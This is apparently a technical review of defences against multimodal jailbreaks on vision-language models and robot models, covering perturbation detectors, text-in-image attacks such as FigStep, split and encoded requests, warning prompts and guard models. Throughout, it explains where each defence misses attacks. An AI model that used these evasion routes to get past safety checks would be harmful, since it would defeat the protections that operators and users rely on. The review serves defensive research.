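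Let T be the vector of the user's text, I the vector of the original image and I_d the vector of a denoised version. CIDER denoises the image for 350 steps and computes a new I_d every 50 steps. It blocks the input if, at any of these points,

cos(T, I) − cos(T, I_d) > τ,

where cos is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is the detection threshold. Otherwise, the model receives the original image. CIDER always uses LLaVA's encoders for this comparison, so it can protect any model, and it adds about one second per input.

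CIDER detected 79.7% of 800 attack inputs. On LLaVA-1.5, it lowered the attack success rate from 60% to 0%, so the inputs it missed would have failed anyway. On MiniGPT-4, the rate fell from 57% to 9%.

A request written legibly in the image should pass this test because denoising leaves the letters in place and hardly changes the similarity. CIDER should also be unreliable against a perturbation designed to produce a false caption, because the user's question is harmless and the attacker has no reason to move the image's vector towards it. Xu and colleagues designed CIDER only for optimised jailbreaks and call its effect on other kinds uncertain.

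### Comparing the answers to altered copies

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) checks whether the model's answers change when the image is altered. It makes eight copies of the image and, choosing at random, rotates each copy, blurs it or reduces its number of colours. The model answers the user's question for each copy, and JailGuard converts the answers into vectors and calculates the similarity of every pair.

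It then divides each row of this table by its sum, which gives a distribution Qᵢ showing how answer i relates to all eight answers. The difference between two answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) log(Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k)).

If any Dᵢⱼ reaches the threshold, 0.025 for images, JailGuard flags the input.

Suppose the model gives the same harmful answer to seven copies and refuses the eighth. If the refusal has a similarity of 0.6 to the other answers, the largest divergence is about 0.065 and JailGuard raises an alarm. If the similarity is 0.8, the largest divergence is about 0.012 and JailGuard misses the attack. If the model gives the same harmful answer to all eight copies, the divergence is zero.

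JailGuard therefore depends on the model's own refusals. Rotation or blurring may break a jailbreak, but JailGuard can detect this only if the model then refuses. A model without safety training would answer the harmful request in every copy, and because the answers agreed, JailGuard would treat the input as harmless. Zhang and colleagues exclude such models from JailGuard's scope. The answers would also agree if the model refused every copy, so JailGuard separately flags an input when all the answers contain refusal phrases. In Xu and colleagues' tests, JailGuard's detection rate ranged from 32% with the weakly trained InstructBLIP to 94% with GPT-4V. Visual prompt injection can produce disagreement without a refusal, because the model may return to the user's task when the planted instruction fails.

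JailGuard should miss any attack whose meaning survives the alterations. A drawing of a weapon still shows a weapon after rotation, and a model that reads well can read tilted or blurred words. Zhang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Their image tests on MiniGPT-4 included 200 perturbed images and 200 images containing written words. JailGuard caught 353 of these 400 attacks, so it must have caught at least 153 of the images with words. But MiniGPT-4 is an early model, and rotation may have made the words unreadable to it. If so, JailGuard would become less effective against written requests as models get better at reading.

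Zhang and colleagues also found that many of the attacks JailGuard missed were requests close to the limit of what the model would answer anyway. Some of its false alarms came from open-ended questions, such as a request for group names, which get different answers each time even without an attack.

### Choosing the detection threshold

Every detector of this kind reduces an input to a number and compares it with a threshold. Raising the threshold lets through more harmless inputs, but also more attacks.

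JailGuard's image results show how severe this trade-off can be. Its accuracy was 82.9%, but the published rates imply that it flagged about 124 of 600 harmless inputs, or 21%. Attacks made up 40% of the test set; if only one input in 1,000 were an attack, JailGuard would raise more than 200 false alarms for every attack it caught. These rates may also be too favourable, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold on 70% of their data and then reported results on all of it.

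The number of copies has a similar effect to the threshold. As Zhang and colleagues increased it from 2 to 32, the share of image attacks detected rose from 60% to 100%. But for most ways of altering the input, accuracy peaked at between 6 and 14 copies and then declined. A single unusual answer triggers an alarm, so each extra copy of a harmless image adds another chance of a false alarm.

A threshold may also perform differently on inputs unlike those used to set it. Xu and colleagues set CIDER's threshold so that 95% of clean images would pass, but they paired those images with unrelated harmful requests. On MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about images, CIDER lowered the protected models' performance by about 30%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its policy of refusing whenever it raises an alarm. The calibration may also have contributed, because an ordinary question usually refers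 to something in the image, so the similarity between the two can fall when denoising removes detail, even without an attack. CIDER preserved performance when it gave the model the denoised image instead of refusing, but this greatly weakened the defence.

### Describing the image in words

*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) uses altered images in a way that could also catch written requests. The system first compares an input with small sets of known harmful and harmless examples, and runs the full check only if the input looks suspicious. In the full check, one tool marks the regions that attract the most and the least attention, another cuts out the foreground, and a third extracts any text. GPT-4o then describes the resulting images, and the protected model receives these descriptions with the user's text and an instruction to refuse if the combination could lead to harm.

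This puts the request back into the form that safety training covers best. Unlike JailGuard, it also doesn't need the model's responses to differ, because a harmful phrase can trigger a refusal even if it appears in every version of the image.

Wang, Fok and Thing tested DefenSee on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of 1,680 harmful requests, each presented as written words, a generated picture or both. On MiniGPT-4, the attack success rate was 1.70% for words, 1.58% for pictures and 0.92% for both, compared with 46% to 49% without a defence. Across the two models tested, DefenSee wrongly refused 12% to 14% of harmless questions.

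MiniGPT-4 dates from 2023, so its low attack success rates with DefenSee are weak evidence for current models. The much more capable GPT-4o described the images, so the test partly measures how well a strong model can protect a weak one. A current model that reads images well would gain less from this help. The gain was already smaller on LLaVA, the second model tested, where attacks succeeded 0.03% to 0.12% of the time with DefenSee and 0.12% to 1.01% of the time with a fixed safety instruction and no image analysis.

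Individual parts of the image analysis also contributed little. The attack success rate on images combining words and pictures was 1.79% with all three tools and at most 2.26% with any one removed, judged by refusal phrases alone. The descriptions and the final instruction probably accounted for most of the defence's effect.

The measurements also have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tuned DefenSee's thresholds on samples from the same benchmarks they used to report results. Their figures average a language model's verdict with the result of a search for refusal phrases. The list of phrases includes "Hello!" and "avoid", which can easily appear in a harmful answer.

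The DefenSee paper does not test pixel-perturbation attacks. A perturbation made for MiniGPT-4 might not affect GPT-4o's description, but it could still affect MiniGPT-4 if that model received the original image. DefenSee would probably also miss any harmful detail that the descriptions leave out.

### Checking vision against a robot's joints

Everything that CIDER and JailGuard compare comes from an input that the attacker can influence. A robot also has sensors in its joints, which measure its position without using the camera. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses these sensors to check what the robot sees. The paper studies models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and patches that disrupt many tasks.

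The check calculates where the arm should appear in the camera image from the joint positions, the arm's shape and the camera's calibration. It then examines the encoder's vectors to find which parts of the image look like the robot to the model. Let πₖ be the share of this evidence at image position k, and dₖ the distance from k to the nearest point where the arm should be. The inconsistency score is

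D = √(Σₖ πₖ dₖ²).

A patch that resembles a second robot arm raises the score by adding evidence far from the real arm. If the score exceeds a threshold, the defence hides suspicious parts of the image from the encoder until the score falls or the defence reaches a limit.

Wang, Xu and Li set the threshold without attack data, by adding random noise patches to clean images and keeping the false alarm rate on these below 5%. In simulation, the check detected 97.8% of attacked frames with the robot model OpenVLA and 93.8% with another, π₀. False alarm rates on clean frames were 1.7% and 0.9%. A false alarm also does less harm here than in CIDER, because the robot keeps working with part of its view hidden. With the defence on, success rates on clean tasks stayed within three percentage points of their usual level.

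The joint-based check's independent signal helped most against an attack that inserted a natural-looking picture of an extra robot arm into the camera image. The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random attacked frame a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. On OpenVLA, five vision-only detectors averaged between 0.50 and 0.78, while the joint-based check averaged 0.97.

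They also tested the defence on a real robot arm instructed to put a toy duck in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and in 5 of 20 with an adversarial patch. With the defence added, it succeeded in 16 of 20, and the defence detected the patch in every trial. The improvement is large, but the test was small and covered only one task and one type of patch.

The check relies on accurate camera calibration, so a knocked camera can trigger an alarm. This is useful for finding faults, but the operator would have to work out whether an attack caused the alarm. The check also does not verify how the robot sees other things. If a patch makes the robot mistake a cup for a bowl without disturbing its view of its own arm, the joint sensors will not reveal the mistake.

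## Harmful requests written or drawn inside an image

A text-in-image attack puts the harmful request in the image and leaves the typed prompt neutral. The image contains no perturbation to remove, so defences try to make the model treat words in an image as it treats typed words.

### Why the same request gets a different answer

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) compiled 500 harmful questions on ten topics and gave them to six open models, both as typed text and as text in an image. They judged the answers by hand and counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts worked. On average, attacks succeeded for 44.8% of typed questions and 82.5% of questions in images.

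The image version also phrases each request differently, which could explain part of the gap. Gong and colleagues checked this on 50 questions by entering the full text of the image version as a typed prompt. The attack then succeeded for 60% of questions with LLaVA-1.5, 30% with MiniGPT-4 and none with CogVLM, compared with 92%, 90% and 82% when the request was in an image.

The models could evidently read the request, since they answered it, but their training to refuse harmful typed requests did not carry over to text in images. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, typed harmful and harmless questions produced separate groups of internal vectors, while the same questions in images produced overlapping groups. This evidence comes from a two-dimensional plot, and CogVLM showed no separation in either format, so the explanation may not cover every model. Filters that check the user's typed message also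 miss requests inside images. According to the programme of a security conference held by OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, many teams add image upload and assume that their text filters still apply.

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) helps to separate the effects of writing and pictures by presenting each request as writing in an image, as a picture and as both. Its questions cover 13 scenarios. In the five that concern politics, government decisions, or legal, financial and medical advice, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 79% to 95% of the questions even when they were typed. In the other eight, such as fraud and malware, the average success rate was 11% for typed questions, 16% with a picture, 55% with writing and 56% with both, so writing accounted for nearly all of the increase over typed questions.

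The HADES test set has 750 harmful instructions in five categories, including violence and privacy violations. *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) first tested the effect of attaching an image while leaving the instructions as typed text. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 26% of instructions without an image, 54% with a blank one and 68% with a related harmful photograph. For GPT-4V, the figures were 5%, 4% and 7%. Some of LLaVA's weakness therefore did not come from reading instructions inside images. The full HADES attack also includes a computed image, which a perturbation defence can act on.

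Newer models resist requests written in images better. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, measured FigStep's success rate at 4.2% on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 15.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and between 28% and 51% on five open models. These rates are not directly comparable with the original 82.5%, because Jia and colleagues used different questions and counted only answers that were harmful, relevant and reasonably detailed. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that typed attacks worked about five times as often as attacks written in images on GPT-4o and about twice as often on Claude, while Qwen3-VL and Mistral were about equally vulnerable to both.

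### When a model looks safe because it cannot read

A low attack success rate can also mean that the model did not understand the image. In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that the smaller MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to 49% of typed requests but only 19.5% of FigStep images. Qwen-VL, which its developers trained to read text in images, gave harmful answers to 11.5% of typed requests and 85.5% of FigStep images. MiniGPT-4 would seem much safer than Qwen-VL if they were compared only on FigStep, even though it gave harmful answers to typed requests far more often.

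Liu and colleagues found that some models misread the words, some described the image when asked for instructions, and some gave answers with too little detail to be harmful. IDEFICS, an early open model, scored well on safety because it wrote irrelevant text. Liu and colleagues therefore measured how often a model refuses as well as how often an attack succeeds. A model that understands a harmful request and declines it should have a high refusal rate and a low attack success rate, and none of the models they tested had both. To deal with weak reading, Li and colleagues gave open models up to five tries at reading the words.

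Jia and colleagues score how closely an answer matches the request, from 1 to 5. One attack that disguises the request succeeded against DeepSeek-VL2 only 0.33% of the time, and the model's answers had an average match of 1.19. Claude Sonnet 4, which also resisted that attack well, averaged 2.27. DeepSeek-VL2's answers were probably so far off the subject that they weren't even refusals, and FigStep's plain text succeeded against it 44.5% of the time. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) likewise score the reliability and risk of 17 models' answers separately.

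A model that is protected only because it reads text in images poorly could lose that protection when an update improves its reading. Better reading does not necessarily make a model less safe, however. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), FigStep succeeded 28% of the time on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 15% of the time on the more capable 8-billion-parameter version.

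### Warning the model to inspect the image

The simplest defence adds a warning to the user's text. Liu and colleagues used one sentence telling the model to refuse harmful questions and explain why. On a small version of their test set, this warning cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 77% to 16%. It helped less on other models, which Liu and colleagues attribute to those models being worse at following instructions.

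Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdaShield*, wrote a longer warning that directs the model to the image. It tells the model to:

1. examine the image for harmful words or objects;
2. consider the image and the instruction together;
3. reply "I am sorry" if the content is harmful;
4. otherwise carry out the instruction.

This warning is the same for every input. The adaptive version builds a collection of warnings in advance. The operator gives the protected model a few harmful requests, and whenever it answers one, a second language model rewrites the warning based on that failure until the protected model refuses. Warnings that also work on a small validation set go into the collection, each stored with the request that produced it.

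CLIP turns the text and image of each new input into vectors, and the system finds the most similar stored request. If the cosine similarity exceeds 0.7, the system adds that request's warning. Otherwise it treats the input as harmless and adds nothing.

| Model | Warning | FigStep success | MM-SafetyBench success | MM-Vet score (ordinary questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 87.2% | 67.7% | 36.8 |
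| | Fixed | 35.6% | 20.6% | 35.2 |
| | Adaptive | 22.3% | 15.4% | 36.3 |
| CogVLM | None | 62.7% | 71.8% | 50.0 |
| | Fixed | 0% | 9.1% | 45.9 |
| | Adaptive | 0% | 1.4% | 51.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | None | 3.3% | 23.9% | 14.8 |
| | Fixed | 0% | 0% | 1.4 |
| | Adaptive | 0% | 0% | 13.9 |

The success rates in the table come from a GPT model that judged the answers. Wang and colleagues' main measure instead counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock phrase such as "I am sorry", which the warning tells the model to use. By that measure, FigStep succeeded 95.7% of the time on undefended MiniGPT-v2, compared with 3.3% according to the GPT judge, apparently because the model was neither refusing nor helping.

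The choice of measure also weakens one of the paper's conclusions. When Wang and colleagues replaced the order to say "I am sorry" with a general instruction not to engage, FigStep's success rate on CogVLM rose from 0% to 81%. They conclude that a warning must tell the model what to reply. But they used the phrase count for this comparison, so a refusal worded differently would have counted as a successful attack.

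The fixed warning can make a model refuse harmless requests. With the warning, MiniGPT-v2 resisted every attack, but its score on ordinary questions fell from 14.8 to 1.4. The final step in the warning limits this effect. Without that step, CogVLM's score fell from 45.9 to 14.3.

The adaptive version mostly avoids the problem by leaving harmless inputs unchanged. Picking the best-matching warning adds little. On LLaVA, 15.2% of MM-SafetyBench attacks succeeded by the phrase count with the matched warning, compared with 18.2% with a random warning from the collection. The similarity check may have been tested on easy cases, because FigStep images share a plain layout quite unlike most photographs in ordinary test questions. A photographed letter or a page of lecture notes would be a harder test for false alarms.

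Coverage also depends on which requests are stored. With a collection built only from plainly harmful scenarios such as fraud and malware, 27.4% of attacks in the remaining scenarios succeeded on LLaVA. A collection built from all 13 scenarios reduced this to 16.8%. Some refined warnings are also too broad. One instructs the model to refuse any financial suggestion, and a similar rule for health could block a harmless question about how many tablets to take. *SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) uses a classifier to decide whether to block an input, reframe it or pass it on.

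### Replacing the image with a caption

ECSO restores refusals by removing the image. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave five models 1,110 typed harmful requests accompanied by harmless images. Four of the five models answered harmlessly only about 20% of the time with the image attached, but all five came close to 100% without it. The models were also good at recognising harm in their own answers. LLaVA-1.5 correctly classified more than 95% of a balanced set of 1,000 of its answers, with or without the image.

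ECSO combines these two findings:

1. The model answers the user's request as usual.
2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If not, the user receives it.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model writes a caption of the image that includes whatever is relevant to the user's question.
4. The model answers again from the question and the caption, without the image and with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

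If the image contains a written request, the caption will usually repeat it. The request is then ordinary text, and the model has learned to refuse harmful requests in that form. If the caption omits the harmful part, the model no longer has the information it needs to comply.

Gou and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the eight MM-SafetyBench scenarios in which text-only models are reasonably safe. Averaged over these scenarios, the share of harmful answers fell from 52% to 10% for written requests, from 15% to 5% for pictures and from 51% to 14% for both together. (The paper prints higher averages for the undefended model on images with writing, but they do not match its figures for the individual scenarios.)

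The instruction in step 4 contributes to this result, because with ECSO the model answered requests in images more safely than it answered the same requests as plain text without a defence. Removing the image also helps. When Gou and colleagues supplied both the caption and the image in step 4, the share of harmless answers to the 1,110 typed requests fell from 91.8% to 85.6%, and the drop was larger on MM-SafetyBench.

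A false alarm does less harm in ECSO than in a system that refuses outright, because the user still gets an answer. The five models wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of their answers to ordinary questions, and their scores on those tests hardly changed. But average scores can hide worse answers for the few users whose image the system replaced with a caption. A caption of a medicine bottle might give the dose and leave out a warning in small print. In one of Gou and colleagues' examples, the question was about the positions of two elephants. A general caption omitted the positions and the model answered wrongly, but a caption written for that question included them.

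The defence also adds a second pass through the model for every harmless input and two more for every flagged one. Gou and colleagues acknowledge that it can only restore refusals that the language model would already make. They left out the five remaining MM-SafetyBench scenarios because text-only models do badly on them too.

### Both defences on newer models

Retests with FigStep on newer models favour the warning:

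| Model | No defence | AdaShield | ECSO | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.7% | 1.3% | 8.3% | Jia and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28.0% | 15.0% | 18.5% | *Posterior Reweighting* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.0% | 8.5% | 14.0% | *Posterior Reweighting* |

On Qwen3-VL-8B, AdaShield lowered the score for ordinary tasks from 72.1 to 70.8. ECSO lowered it to 69.7 and stopped fewer attacks than AdaShield.

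One likely reason is that the safety gap between image and text inputs, which ECSO was built to close, has shrunk. If Qwen3-VL is about as vulnerable to harmful requests typed in an image as to those in a text prompt, turning the image into text cannot restore many refusals. The self-check may also work less well on the attacks that still succeed. A model that fails to detect harm in a request may also fail to detect it in its own answer, and then ECSO never reaches the caption step.

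How much AdaShield appears to impair answers to harmless requests depends heavily on which requests researchers test. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) tests defences on MM-SafetyBench++, which includes both safe and unsafe requests. Among the existing defences, AdaShield produced the most refusals of unsafe requests, but it also substantially reduced the number and quality of answers to safe ones. ECSO had little effect on the unsafe requests. The small losses on Qwen3-VL are therefore weak evidence that a warning won't affect answers to sensitive but legitimate questions.

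Models that write out their reasoning before answering remain harder to defend. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) tests such models with FigStep and finds that AdaShield reduces attack success but still lets many attacks through.

### Reading the text and filtering it

A more direct approach is to extract the words with text-recognition software, add them to the user's message and run an ordinary text filter on the result. The filter can block the input before it reaches the model, so this works even if the model has no safety training and its weights are inaccessible.

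*DIVA* (2026) reports that a standard text-recognition tool found the harmful keyword in every image it checked across the five HADES categories, including images with pixel changes. Gong and colleagues nevertheless found that text recognition, random noise and changes to the system prompt were ineffective defences against FigStep. Jia and colleagues suggest that open models are more vulnerable to FigStep because they lack strong text-recognition filters or guard models. They did not test this, and better safety training could also explain why the closed models did well. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) edits text in images rather than filtering it, but it corrects for misleading labels, not harmful requests.

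A text filter has nothing to check in a picture that contains no words. This limitation matters more for models such as InternVL3.5-8B than it did for LLaVA-1.5, on which pictures alone were a weak attack. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' study of safety neurons, InternVL3.5-8B refused written requests more often than harmful pictures, so a text filter mainly protects such a model against the kind of request it already refuses more often.

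Extracted words can also be hard to judge on their own. The name of a strong painkiller is harmless on a medicine bottle when the user asks about the dose, but it could also complete a dangerous request. A filter that blocks the name will stop ordinary questions about medicines, and one that allows it may miss an attack. *DIVA* concludes that a useful filter would have to consider the extracted text, the picture and the user's prompt together.

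## Requests split or disguised across image and text, and models that screen them

In a split-intent attack, the image and the typed message are each harmless until the model combines them, so text recognition does not help. The main defence is a guard model, which can screen the image and text together or check the model's answer.

### Why two separate checks can both pass

Suppose an operator wants to keep the number 12 out of a conversation. A user sends an image of the number 7 and asks the model in text to add 5 to it. Separate image and text filters let the request through because neither finds a 12, and the model answers 12. A filter strict enough to block the 7 or the 5 would also block many harmless inputs.

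He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, built realistic test cases of this kind by crossing two images with two requests. In one group, the images show two parts of a lifting sling, one of them visibly damaged. One request is about lifting a load, the other about a lesson with nothing on the sling. Let fᵢⱼ be 1 if image i and request j are risky in combination, and 0 otherwise. The interaction between image and request is

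Δ = (f₀₀ − f₀₁) − (f₁₀ − f₁₁).

Only the damaged part combined with lifting counts as risky, so Δ = (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. A rule that blocks an input when either separate check fails must misclassify at least one of these four pairs.

A model that screens these requests must read the image and text together, but that is often not enough. In 60 groups where Δ was not zero, the general models Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B never judged all four combinations correctly. JudiAct, a guard the same researchers trained for such cases, judged all four correctly in 19 groups.

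Some harms are also hard for an image filter to detect. A picture can easily show a bomb or violence, but Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that fraud, privacy violations and economic harm are difficult to infer from an image alone.

FlowGuard, the detector in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026), looks for signs of a mismatch rather than judging the content. It compares what the model predicts from the image alone, from the text alone and from both. This relies on the assumption that the predictions fit together for ordinary inputs and diverge under attack, which seems doubtful for questions whose answer depends on combining the two. For example, if the image shows "7" and the text is "add 5", the request is harmless, but neither input alone predicts 12.

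### Divided, encoded and distracting inputs

The abilities a guard needs depend on how the attack evades detection. HIMRD splits the harmful intent between image and text, so a guard has to read them together. MML encodes the content, and the model must reconstruct the request before it can answer. A guard that reads both inputs can still miss an MML attack if it cannot or does not reconstruct the request.

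CS-DJ uses a distracting layout to draw the model's attention away from the harmful content, while JOOD uses an unusual one to make the input unlike the examples in safety training. A guard model could in principle recognise harmful content that the protected model misses, but it may fail in the same way if it learned from similar examples.

Jia and colleagues measured how often each attack succeeded without an added defence:

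| Attack | What defeats the check | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIMRD | Divided intent | 5.1% | 0.5% | 30.6% | 44.3% |
| MML | Encoded content | 15.3% | 7.5% | 50.7% | 54.7% |
| CS-DJ | Distracting layout | 9.7% | 14.3% | 32.0% | 21.6% |
| JOOD | Unfamiliar input | 4.9% | 1.4% | 21.4% | 26.7% |

MML was the most successful of the four attacks on three of these models, but CS-DJ was the most successful on Claude Sonnet 4. Jia and colleagues put HIMRD and MML in one category, "hidden risks". Treating them separately is more useful when choosing a guard, because in the team's tests on GPT-4o, Llama Guard 4 stopped most HIMRD attacks but almost no MML attacks.

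### What guard models read and how they decide

*ProGuard* (2025) defines a guard's task formally. The guard G receives a query Q, which can include text and images, a list of risk categories T and, optionally, the protected model's answer R:

G(Q, R, T) → (y_q, y_r, y_c).

The labels y_q and y_r mark the query and the answer as safe or unsafe. If either is unsafe, y_c gives the risk category.

Jia and colleagues placed four guards before the protected model and three after it:

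| Guard | Position | What it reads | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Before | Mainly the image | Safety rating, category and reason |
| Llama Guard 4 | Before | Text and images | Safe or unsafe, by hazard category |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Before | Text and images | Written reasoning, then a verdict |
| QGuard | Before | Text and images | Risk score, compared with a threshold |
| Llama Guard 3 | After | Text of the request and answer | Safe or unsafe |
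| ShieldLM | After | Answer | Safe or unsafe |
| MLLM-Protector | After | Answer | Verdict, then a rewritten answer if harmful |

These positions are not fixed, since Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL can also check answers.

LlavaGuard's developers designed it largely for sorting image collections, so it is poorly suited to requests that are only partly in the image. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Meta made it by pruning a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and fine-tuning the result to classify content under the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium. GuardReasoner-VL starts from Qwen2.5-VL and learns to write out its reasoning, first from examples and then through reinforcement learning with a reward that depends partly on the reasoning's length.

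QGuard uses a general model without any safety fine-tuning. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *QGuard*, put 35 yes-or-no questions about each input to InternVL-2.5, which has 4 billion parameters. One question is whether the input contains threatening language. QGuard does not use the written reply. It takes the model's scores for the two possible words, z_yes and z_no, and calculates

p(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

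It then builds a graph that links each question to a group of related questions, with p(yes) as the weight of the link. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking linked web pages, gives each point n in the graph an importance PR(n). The risk score is

R = Σₙ PR(n) × (total weight of the links leaving n),

and QGuard blocks the input if R exceeds a threshold. An operator can see which questions drew a "yes", and can respond to a new kind of attack by adding questions instead of retraining the guard.

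Some models screen the finished answer. Llama Guard 3 checks the text of both the request and the answer, but not the image. MLLM-Protector uses a small detector to check the answer for harm and a second model to rewrite it if the detector finds any. This may give the user something more useful than a refusal, but Wang, Fok and Thing criticise the method as slow and note that it needs a lot of high-quality training data and computing power.

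### Guards released in 2026

The newest guards can judge the image, the request and the answer together. For *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) trained a guard on about 2.5 million text examples and 600,000 examples with images. Some examples pair an image with text that is harmless alone, as is the image, but unsafe in combination. Several models labelled the unlabelled and disputed examples, and the researchers kept only those on which the models agreed. More than a million examples contain reasoning that checks the input against a list of rules, one rule at a time.

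Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

0.8 × (correct safe-or-unsafe verdict) + 0.2 × (correct category).

In its hybrid mode, SingGuard first gives a quick verdict and calculates its confidence as p(verdict) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe)). It writes out its reasoning only if the confidence is below a threshold. Quick verdicts alone took 0.43 seconds per input and averaged an F1 score of 0.902 on image-and-text tests. Reasoning about every input raised the score to 0.910 but took 7.28 seconds. The hybrid mode scored 0.909 in 0.67 seconds, so on these tests reasoning about every input gained little for the extra time.

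*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents NVIDIA's guard model, which is built on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Of the images in its human-labelled training data, 99% are real photographs or text on a plain background, whereas many older safety datasets rely on generated pictures, which are often blurry. On average, the guard wrongly flagged 3.0% of harmless diagrams, exam questions and documents. Most of these errors involved documents, which can look like private material.

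JudiAct first writes three short notes, on what the input establishes, what condition the help depends on and which rule applies. It then chooses whether to allow the request, add a warning, ask for clarification or refuse. If a user asks for directions to the lift and the photograph shows a fire, a guard that can only allow or refuse must either send the user towards the lift or withhold help. JudiAct can instead have the model warn the user and describe a safe way out.

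*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a guard that runs inside the protected model and classifies its internal signals. The table gives each guard's reported F1 score:

| Guard | Test material | F1 | Other guards or models on the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-8B | Eight image-and-text datasets | 0.91 | LLaVAShield 0.88, Llama Guard 4 0.50 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Requests from two image-and-text datasets | 0.81 | Gemma 3-4B 0.68 |
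| PGuard on Qwen3.5-9B | Requests from eight image-and-text datasets | 0.74 | Llama Guard 4 0.47 |
| PGuard on Qwen3.5-9B | Answers from two image-and-text datasets | 0.80 | Llama Guard 4 0.51 |
| JudiAct | Three datasets, one of them text only | 0.75 | Shieldstral-3B 0.76, Llama Guard 4 0.59 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, and each team tested its own guard. Most of the datasets consist mainly of ordinary harmful requests, so a high average is weak evidence that a guard catches split or encoded ones.

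### Why similar guards reach different verdicts

Llama Guard 4 probably relies mostly on words and LlavaGuard mostly on pictures. In the PGuard tests, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.61 on MM-SafetyBench, where much of the harmful content is written, and 0.13 on VLSBench, where the text does not reveal the risk in the picture. LlavaGuard scored 0.27 and 0.64, respectively. Bai and colleagues independently found nearly the same pattern. An operator who tested the guards on only one of these datasets could easily pick the wrong guard.

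A guard's record on ordinary harmful requests is also a poor guide to how it handles disguised ones. Bai and colleagues' own benchmark has a part with ordinary image-and-text inputs and another with attacks, including requests split between image and text. The table shows the share of unsafe inputs that each model caught:

| Model | Ordinary inputs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 92% | 37% |
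| Llama Guard 4 | 67% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, not trained as a guard | 97% | 27% |
| LLaVAShield | 99.7% | 98% |
| SingGuard-8B | 99.6% | 92% |

LLaVAShield caught the most attacks, but 41% of the inputs it flagged in that part were harmless, compared with 11% for SingGuard-8B. SingGuard-8B's training on split requests is the most likely reason it outperformed GuardReasoner-VL. However, the same team made the training data and the benchmark in similar ways, so SingGuard may do worse on attacks that someone else designed.

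The 4-billion-parameter SingGuard caught only 67% of the attacks, while the 2-billion-parameter version caught 92%. This could mean that the training doesn't reliably help. The 67% could also be a mistake in the paper, because the 4-billion-parameter model's four published figures for images are identical to its figures on a multilingual text test.

The way an operator questions a model also affects how well it screens inputs. When Lee and colleagues asked InternVL-2.5 directly whether an input was harmful, its F1 score on images with text was 0.28. QGuard, which asks the same model 35 questions, scored 0.81. Much of that advantage may come from tuning rather than from the extra questions. On the text prompts in the WildGuardMix dataset, the single question scored 0.78. Averaging the answers to all the questions and blocking above 0.5 scored only 0.58, while PageRank with a threshold tuned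 to that dataset scored 0.80. The single question had no such tuning. The image test was also fairly easy, because all the harmful examples came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, so a guard could score well by noticing differences in style.

When a request is encoded, the guard must also decode it. A large protected model may manage this when a smaller guard cannot, and even a capable guard may not try if it is told only to give a quick label. Yet in Jia and colleagues' tests, QGuard stopped nearly all MML attacks, while LlavaGuard, Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL stopped almost none. It seems unlikely that QGuard's small model was so much better at decoding. It may have reacted to the strange appearance of the inputs, in which case it would also block harmless puzzles or scrambled pictures. Testing it on harmless content encoded the same way would settle the question.

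### Screening the answer instead

Even a well-disguised request succeeds only if the model gives a usable answer. In the example with the numbers, a guard can check the answer for 12 without analysing how the request combined 7 and 5.

Jia and colleagues' results partly support this. Llama Guard 3 cannot process images, but it cut the success of MML on GPT-4o by almost two thirds by checking the answers. MLLM-Protector stopped nearly all of these attacks. ShieldLM also checked the answers but made almost no difference. A guard can catch an attack when the harmful answer is readable, but only if it recognises the harm.

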